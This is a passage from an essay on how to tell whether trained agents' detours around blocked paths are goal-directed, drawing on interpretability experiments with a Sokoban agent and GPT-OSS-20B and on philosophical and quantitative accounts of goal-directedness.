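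To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels that could be solved by a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short one. They edited its memory to mark squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and added an arrow pointing to the start of the long route. The edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tried this on 200 levels for the agent's own path and 200 for the path of a box, and repeated it with random vectors as a control.

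| Layer of the network edited | Agent took the long path | Same, random vectors | Box took the long path | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is effectively a blocked-path test in which the block exists only in the agent's plan. The agent took the other route even though the board hadn't changed, so the decoded plan does influence the route, most clearly for the agent's own movements. But the edit also supplied the first step of the detour, so these success rates don't measure how often the agent would have found the longer route without help.

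A more direct test adds a wall across the agent's planned route when it is partway through a level. In the published examples, the decoded plan changes from the blocked route to one around the wall. This is about as close as anyone has come to watching a trained network replan. However, the levels were designed to make the plans easy to see, and the examples come without a success rate, so they don't show how reliably the agent replans.

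The agent also formed plans on boards with extra boxes, and even on boards where it was not present. This suggests that during training it learned a general procedure for connecting boxes to targets, which is much more than a stored route. A response such as "try the next opening" would not explain a plan that changes before the agent has moved.

### A language model on a grid

Plans are harder to find in a large language model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights. The model received a complete text map of a small grid, reasoned in writing and moved one square at a time toward a goal.

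The researchers changed the grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting, rotating or transposing them, or by swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference over 300 pairs of grids. This counts against an explanation based on habits such as favouring one side of the grid.

Other perturbations did affect the model. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, which now had no use, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. The model made few bad moves in these grids, but 75% of those bad moves were toward the key. When there were two equally short paths to the goal and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a learned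 response to keys was competing with the goal in its instructions, and someone who saw only the runs with a door would have had no reason to suspect it.

They then used probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The best probe, a small neural network, labelled about 70% to 76% of squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it often missed walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one. This fits the idea that the model was pursuing the goal with an imprecise picture of the grid. But some of these matches would occur by chance, because in open areas two of the four directions are often equally good. In the most maze-like grids, where chance matches are rarer, the figure was only 37%. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly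 better than the reconstructed one, so the probe must have missed some of the information the model was using.

A separate decoder predicted the model's next ten moves at once. From activations before the written reasoning, it got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five all right 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for random guessing. From activations after the reasoning, it predicted the first move much more accurately, at 66.5%, but longer sequences less accurately. The activations contain some information about a route, though far less than Bush and colleagues found in the Sokoban agent.

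The interventions were also less successful. The researchers copied in activations from runs where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activations at every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Editing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map did not change the moves. The researchers describe these experiments as preliminary, and the model may spread the information over many layers. For now, the evidence that GPT-OSS-20B uses the decoded maps is much weaker than the evidence for the taxi network or the Sokoban agent.

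No paths closed during the main experiments, and the model could see every wall from the start. The researchers had also tested it on grids that it uncovered as it moved, which is closer to meeting an unexpected barrier. On those grids, it retraced its steps needlessly and walked toward dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same kinds of mistakes. Newer models may well do better, given GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

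### Could a decoded plan be a memory?

Suppose the table agent is at the junction with four corridors and has just bumped into the barrier at A. Its stored entry is "enter B", so a probe could read B from its activations before it moves, and overwriting the entry with "enter C" would send it down C. The agent would have a decodable plan that controls its behaviour, although the detour came from memory. A network that had stored whole routes could pass the same decoding and overwriting tests with a ten-step plan.

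Decoding and steering can therefore show that a route is present in the network before the agent takes it, and that the agent acts on it. This helps with P3 because it rules out agents that merely react to each barrier as they meet it. It doesn't show where the route came from, and how a plan develops is more informative about that than the finished plan. The Sokoban agent's plans began with routes that did not work and improved with extra computation, which is hard to explain if the agent was recalling complete solutions. It could still have been recalling short pieces, such as the usual way to get a box out of a corridor, and joining them together.

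One way to separate recall from planning is to edit the network's representation of the world without editing its plan. In the Sokoban agent, researchers could look for the activations that mark a square as a wall and switch them on for an open square, without adding an arrow for another route. In the taxi network, they could change where one street appears to lead and see whether the taxi turns off several moves before reaching it. If the network computes the route from its map, the route should change as soon as the map does, whereas a recalled route should stay the same until the agent reaches the edited location.

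## Whether a detour learned in training can still be goal-directed

An agent may recall a route instead of computing it and still take that route because of where it leads. The usual objection to blocked-path tests overlooks this possibility. Written out in full, it has three premises:

- O1. The agent learned the detour in training.
- O2. An agent that learned a response in training merely repeats it.
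- O3. Merely repeating a response is not goal-directed.
- Conclusion. The detour is not goal-directed.

O1 is a factual claim about what training covered, and critics who make it are often right. O2 and O3 are each plausible, but on different readings of "merely". If the word means that the agent would respond the same way regardless of where the response led, O3 is true, but O1 gives little reason to believe O2. If it means only that the agent has made the response before, O2 is trivially true, but O3 is doubtful because people often do familiar things to reach their goals.

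### A commuter with two lines

Suppose a commuter usually takes the Red Line home. One evening it is shut, so she takes the Green Line, as she has dozens of times before. She takes it because it gets her home. If she had just moved somewhere the Green Line doesn't serve, she would have looked for a bus.

Her colleague has also taken the Green Line during every closure. When he sees the shutters down, he walks to the other platform without thinking, and the week after he moves house, he is halfway to his old flat before he notices. The two commuters have had the same practice at the detour and make it the same way on an ordinary evening. O1 is true of both, but O2 is true only of him.

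The training record is mostly evidence about where a route came from, not about why the agent takes it now. An agent can take a detour it learned in training because the detour leads to the goal. It can also take a new path without taking the goal into account, as when it follows the clockwise rule at the junction with four corridors and goes down a path it has never walked.

A third commuter is harder to classify. Years ago he compared the lines, chose the Green Line as his backup because it went home, and stopped thinking about it. He now takes it out of habit, and he has the habit because the line got him home. Accounts of goal-directedness disagree about whether that history is enough to make tonight's trip goal-directed.

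### What training rewarded the detour for

The philosopher Larry Wright made history central to his account of functions. Godfrey-Smith (1993) says in *Functions* that Wright's 1973 article on the subject "decisively re-oriented" the debate. For Wright, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. *Function and Teleology* illustrates this kind of view with windscreen wipers, which manufacturers put on cars because they remove water.

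The table agent's entry "enter B" meets both conditions. Reward strengthened the entry because entering B led to the goal, and the agent now reaches the goal because the table contains it. On this account, O1 does not count against the detour, since the training history gives the detour its purpose. The account also handles failure well, because "enter B" is still for reaching the goal when B is closed, just as worn-out wipers are still for removing water.

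Robert Cummins, another philosopher, objected that what a thing does cannot explain why it is there. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* gives his reasoning, which is that a heart pumps nothing until it exists, so its pumping plays no part in causing it to be there. Wright's defenders reply that the pumping of earlier hearts explains the presence of later ones. Training a network literally works this way, because the reward that followed earlier entries into B changed the weights that produce the next one.

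A more serious worry is that this kind of purpose belongs to the response and not to the agent, just as a heart is for pumping blood but doesn't pursue circulation. Training rewarded the CoinRun agents for running right because that reached the coin. On Wright's account, their running was therefore for the coin, even though most of them ignored the coin once researchers moved it. A defender can fairly answer that the account is meant to explain why the response exists, not to predict what the agent will do next, but people who run blocked-path tests usually want that prediction.

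Judging whether a workaround is goal-directed by its history also gives odd results for language models. If developers train a model only on recorded runs that ended well, a workaround stays in the data because it worked. A model that learns the same workaround from unfiltered text learns it because people wrote it down often, and whether it worked matters only indirectly. Two coding agents could then behave identically even though only one has a workaround with the history needed to count as goal-directed.

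### Counting the disturbances

In the mid-twentieth century, Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directedness by patterns of behaviour. Braithwaite used the term *plasticity* for a system's ability to reach the same end by different causal chains in different circumstances. On this account, a system is more goal-directed if it can overcome more disturbances. This resembles James's criterion of a fixed end and varying means, but makes no claim about a mind.

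On this account, whether a detour is goal-directed doesn't depend on where it came from. Engineers build in every correction a homing missile can make, and the missile still follows a target that swerves. The account also fits the blocked-path test closely, because counting the blocks an agent gets around is a way of measuring plasticity.

However, the count may not distinguish between the agents of interest. At the junction, A, B and C can each be open or closed, and seven of the eight arrangements leave the goal reachable. If the table agent's untrained entry sends it back to A, it fails only when A and B are both closed, so it succeeds in six of the seven. In four of those six, A is open and the agent walks down it. If only the three arrangements with A closed count, the table agent succeeds in two, while the rule and the planner succeed in all three and so get the same plasticity score.

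The account also seems to include things with no goal, such as a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any starting point on the bowl's side. Nagel replied that the relevant parts of a goal-directed system must be able to vary independently. The marble's position fixes the force that pulls it back, but a missile's rudder could be in any position for a given heading, so it is significant that the rudder moves to the right one. This requirement excludes the marble but not the table agent, because the entries in the agent's table could have held any action.

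### How well a goal predicts the behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a number. For a single choice among $n$ options, it is

$$\mathrm{MEG} = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

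Here $d$ is the choice the system makes in situation $s$, and $\pi_\beta$ is the probability that a hypothetical agent pursuing the goal would make the same choice. The constant $\beta$ is that agent's competence. When $\beta$ is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when it is high, the agent nearly always chooses the best option. The measure is how much better the goal predicts the system's choices than random guessing does.

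In the standard example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese, and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting prediction gives this a probability of 0.8, for an average log score of $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$. Random guessing scores $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$, so the mouse's goal-directedness score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get the maximum score, 0.69, but so would one that always ran away from it. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

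They also tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff along one edge. An ideal agent scored 37.8 when only one square counted as the goal and 16.8 when three did. Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it, just as a detour is weaker evidence of a goal when the no-goal baseline is high.

Like plasticity, this account doesn't depend on where a response came from. It usefully turns a vague question into a comparison between predictions, whose result is a degree rather than a yes or no. But the table, the rule and the planner behave identically at the junction as long as only A closes, so they all get the same score. The hypothesis "this agent enters B after bumping into A" also predicts the table's behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the "goal" is to perform its own actions, so the researcher has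 to decide in advance which outcomes could count as goals.

The scores also describe behaviour only in the situations tested. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring behaviour after deliberate changes to the environment as well, which would help distinguish the three agents, but they left this for later work.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that is a problem for any account based only on behaviour. Its programmers have listed every possible typed conversation of a certain length in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts the same way and prints the next line. It would pass any conversation test of that length, but Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster, because all the intelligence belonged to the programmers.

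The usual reply is that no such list could exist. In a 10-by-10 maze, for example, each of the 180 inner walls can be present or absent, which gives $2^{180} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{54}$ arrangements. That is more than the number of atoms in the Earth, even before counting different goal positions. An agent that does well in a random sample of these mazes must be using a method that needs less memory than looking up whole mazes.

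Block had anticipated this reply. His claim was about what intelligence is, so the machine only needs to be possible, however large its list would have to be. If the machine lacks intelligence, then intelligence cannot consist in behaviour alone. Someone who shares Dennett's view could also reject Block's conclusion that the machine lacks intelligence.

The size of the list still matters in tests of real agents, but it is of limited help because a complete list for the junction would be small. It would need an entry for every combination of the set of corridors already found closed (16 possibilities), the possible location of the goal (4) and whether the goal is worthwhile or worthless (2), for a total of 128 entries. A list of that size could match the planner in all of these cases.

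An agent can't store the table for the large mazes, but a wall-following rule takes only a few lines and works in every maze without loops. The argument from size therefore rules out a stored table but not a simple rule.

### If the same action led somewhere else

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Their concern was similar to the one raised by Block's machine, but on a smaller scale. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

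Their example is a mouse on ice. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. Setting off to the right gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

compared with 0.30 for setting off to the left. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse went the wrong way three times out of four, the two figures would swap. A mouse that learned of the change and wanted the cheese would now set off to the left in order to end up on the right.

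This test also works on a detour the agent has already taken. The experimenter could leave A closed and redraw the map so that B is a dead end and D leads to the goal. The table agent and the rule-following agent would still go to B first. The planner would go to D, which is evidence that its usual choice of B depended on where B led, even if it had taken B a thousand times in training.

It is harder to say whether retraining counts as adapting. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, the thermostat would behave as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat and the process that created it together are. They say the same of most policies learned by reinforcement learning, because a frozen policy generally does not adapt, but training in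 a different environment would have produced a different policy.

On this view, the table agent's detour is goal-directed only if the system includes training. Training did select the detour because of where it led. But every trained agent passes the test when training is included, so we can't use the result to predict what this agent will do when B stops leading to the goal.

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, objected that its method requires researchers to label some variables as mechanisms, or rules by which the world works, but gives no criterion for doing so. This objection applies directly to the planner. Its behavior is the same either way, but it counts as adapting its policy when the map changes if researchers label the map a mechanism, and as having one fixed policy that responds to maps if they label the map an input.

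Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on the variables in the model. Experimenters can avoid most of this problem by stating what they will change, how the agent could detect the change, and whether its weights may be updated.

### When the outcome loses its value

Psychologists who study animals usually require more of a goal-directed action than sensitivity to where it leads. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* quotes Anthony Dickinson's definition, under which a goal-directed action depends on a representation of the causal relation between the action and its outcome, and a representation of the outcome's current value. *Actions and Habits* (2018) calls these the belief criterion and the desire criterion. An action that fails either criterion is a habit or some other automatic response.

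The main test of the desire criterion is *outcome devaluation*, in which the experimenter makes the outcome less attractive and checks whether the animal still works for it. In the classic experiment, published in 1982, Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Some rats made 100 rewarded presses and others made 500. Away from the lever, he gave the rats pellets followed by a drug that made them ill, so that they stopped wanting the pellets. He then returned them to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, so the rats could not learn during the test that pressing produced something they now disliked.

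The rats with 100 rewarded presses pressed less than similar rats that still liked the pellets. Rats with 500 pressed about as much as their comparison group. Both groups had learned the same response from the same kind of reward, but the response depended on the pellets' current value only in the group with less practice. This is direct evidence against O2, because learning a response did not by itself turn it into mere repetition.

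It also suggests, though less securely, that heavy practice can make O2 true. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit et al., 2018) describes five failed attempts to produce the same shift in people. There is also no strong reason to expect training to affect a network the way it affects a rat. *Human and Rodent Homologies in Action Control* (Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) reports evidence from both species that learning what actions lead to and linking situations to responses are separate processes that depend on different brain networks. A trained network need not be divided this way.

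Rats might also press less because making the food unpleasant makes the whole box less exciting. Dickinson and Balleine (1994) point out in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* that surroundings an animal associates with food can affect how it performs, apart from any knowledge of what the action does. To check this, Adams and Dickinson had earlier given rats two foods in the same box, one for pressing the lever and one for free. Spoiling the earned food reduced pressing more than spoiling the free food did, so the effect depended on what pressing produced.

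The same design would work for a stored detour. With frozen weights, the agent can learn of the change only through its observations or memory. Suppose a coding agent is partway through the usual fixes for a package that will not install when it reads a note in the project's files saying that the client no longer needs the spreadsheet. If it keeps repairing the installation, the detour no longer depends on its purpose. If it stops, but still repairs a second installation whose output someone does need, the detour depends on the value of the outcome, even though every step came from public forums. The note should not tell the agent to stop, because obeying an instruction is a different skill.

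Arghal and colleagues ran something close to a devaluation test by accident. The language model they studied sometimes collected a key that had lost its use. But it took the useless key far less often than the useful one, so most of its key-collecting depended on the key's usefulness.

However, an agent can memorize a response to devaluation, just as it can memorize a detour. If outcomes often lost their value in training, the agent could have learned a fixed response of staying put when the goal is worthless. As with detours, experimenters can address this by using an unfamiliar kind of devaluation and cases where a fixed response and a comparison of outcomes lead to different actions. Passing a devaluation test satisfies only the desire criterion. To test the belief criterion, the experimenter has to change what the action leads to, as in the redrawn map.

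### Can anyone measure this objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that the whole project of measuring goal-directedness rests on a mistake. They argue that a measure reveals only how well a researcher's model fits a system, and not a property of the system itself. Most of their examples are variations on the mouse:

- If a mouse runs toward cheese, it may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. There is always a more detailed description of the goal that fits the same behaviour.
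- If there is no cheese in the grid, every path is as good as any other, so a mouse that is searching hard looks the same as one that is wandering.
- If two mice compete, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. The calculations quickly become impractical, and the simpler models assume that this dependence doesn't exist.

They also think that looking inside the system doesn't help, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Classifiers trained to identify a network's task from its weights did no better than chance.

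That experiment only weakly supports such a broad conclusion. Networks can compute the same thing with very different weights, so raw weights are poor evidence of what a network computes. Beckmann and colleagues found the taxi network's compass in its activations and confirmed it by changing the bearing.

The point about descriptions is stronger. Researchers can distinguish any two goals that would lead to different behaviour in some situation, but they can never test every possible refinement of a goal. Still, once they have stated the candidate goals, the result does not depend on the observer. For example, when Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of a CoinRun level permeable, the agents went through it, which was evidence against the wall being their goal. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use them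 only in suitable settings.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, carried out the kind of programme that the sceptics doubt. They avoid the question of what a model ultimately wants by giving it a goal and measuring how far it uses its abilities to achieve it:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of its abilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

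In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them any number of times, but each measurement is noisy. Two blocks picked at random make a 15 cm tower on average. Suppose a model's accuracy on a separate measuring task implies that it could average 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 16.2 cm. Its score is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain it could have made, or $1.2/1.8 \approx 0.67$. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it fully uses the ability it has, so the score separates poor ability from failure to use that ability better than a success rate does.

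Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, and most did not fully use their abilities. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then continued without doing so. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. But the tests all used toy blocks and models from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

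To investigate failed detours, an experimenter could ask an agent directly to find a substitute for a broken tool, then break the tool in the middle of a long job. This could help distinguish an agent that can find the substitute but doesn't try from one that can't find it.

For successful detours, the score does not depend on whether the ability came from memory or planning, because a memorized workaround is also an ability that the agent may or may not use. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in another of their measures, the number of times a model repeats a measurement. Some models got stuck in loops, and the count could not distinguish deliberate persistence from habit.

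### The accounts applied to the junction

The table below applies the five accounts to the agents at the junction. In the basic case, A is closed and all three agents take B.

| Account | Table | Rule | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past selection | Goal-directed, because reward strengthened "enter B" for leading to the goal | Goal-directed, if reward strengthened the rule for the same reason | Goal-directed, if reward strengthened its way of searching for the same reason |
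| Range of disturbances | Somewhat: reaches the goal in two of the three arrangements with A closed | More so: three of three | Same as the rule |
| Prediction from a goal | Same score as the planner while only A closes, lower when B closes too | Same score as the planner while only A closes, lower when it walks into D | Highest score once the test includes both closures |
| Counterfactual adaptation, weights frozen | Not goal-directed: still enters B when the map shows that B is a dead end | Not goal-directed, for the same reason | Goal-directed, if a change to the map counts as a change in what actions do |
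| Counterfactual adaptation, training included | Goal-directed | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
| Represented consequences | Not goal-directed | Not goal-directed | Meets the belief criterion, and is goal-directed if it would also stop when the goal lost its value |
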